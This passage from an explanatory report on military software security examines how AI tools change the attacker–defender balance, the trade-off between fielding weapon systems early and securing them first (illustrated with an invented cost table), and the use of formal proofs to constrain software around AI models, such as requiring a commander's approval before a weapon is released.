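Tools that help both sides equally favor the attacker at first, because the attacker needs only one bug. Once the tools are good enough for the defender to find nearly all the bugs, the advantage shifts sharply to the defender. The example assumes that all bugs are equally hard to find and that repairs and new code add no bugs. AI-written code could add bugs, which is a good reason for the Pentagon to treat such code as unverified.

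The last column matters most for weapons. A defender who finds a bug gains nothing until the fix is installed, and in the meantime attackers still benefit fully from better tools. Engineers wrote and released the corrected Patriot software in five days, but it reached Dhahran a day late. Some American weapons can receive new software only at particular bases. AI can shorten the programming, but crews still have to fly aircraft back to base or wait for a safe moment to take a battery out of action.

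AI changes several quantities in the first section's formula. In the original example, the secure version was 12 months away, the chance of exploitation was 50 percent and the retrofit bill was 20. The lead would last only eight months, so fielding now gained eight months of benefit at 10 units a month, or 80. Suppose AI shortens the wait for the secure version to three months and cuts the retrofit bill to 5, but raises the chance of exploitation to 90 percent.

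| Invented example, with exploitation detected after 2 months | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from fielding now | 80 | 30 |
| Expected cost of fielding now | 35 | 32 |
| Net result | +45 | −2 |

Fielding the system immediately was clearly worthwhile before, but it is now about as good as securing it first. The expected loss from attacks has hardly changed, because cheaper repairs offset the higher chance of attack. The gain from fielding early has shrunk, because securing the system takes much less time. So AI tools that make a system quick to secure can be a reason to secure it first. An army whose engineers have such tools but whose approvals still take a year would not get the shorter wait.

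Defenders can also use AI to prove that software lacks certain flaws. Engineers state a property mathematically, such as that no incoming message can make a program write outside its own memory. They then write a proof that the code has this property, and a small program checks every step. A correct proof rules out the flaw, which testing cannot do. These proofs used to take specialists so long that few programs justified the expense. AI can now do much of the work, and the checker will reject its mistakes.

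A proof covers only the requirements that engineers thought to state. The first NGC2 prototype let users open files above their clearance without exploiting a coding error. No one can yet define "identifies the right building" precisely enough to prove that a model does it. Engineers can instead prove that the software around the model will not, for example, release a weapon without a commander's approval, whatever the model recommends.
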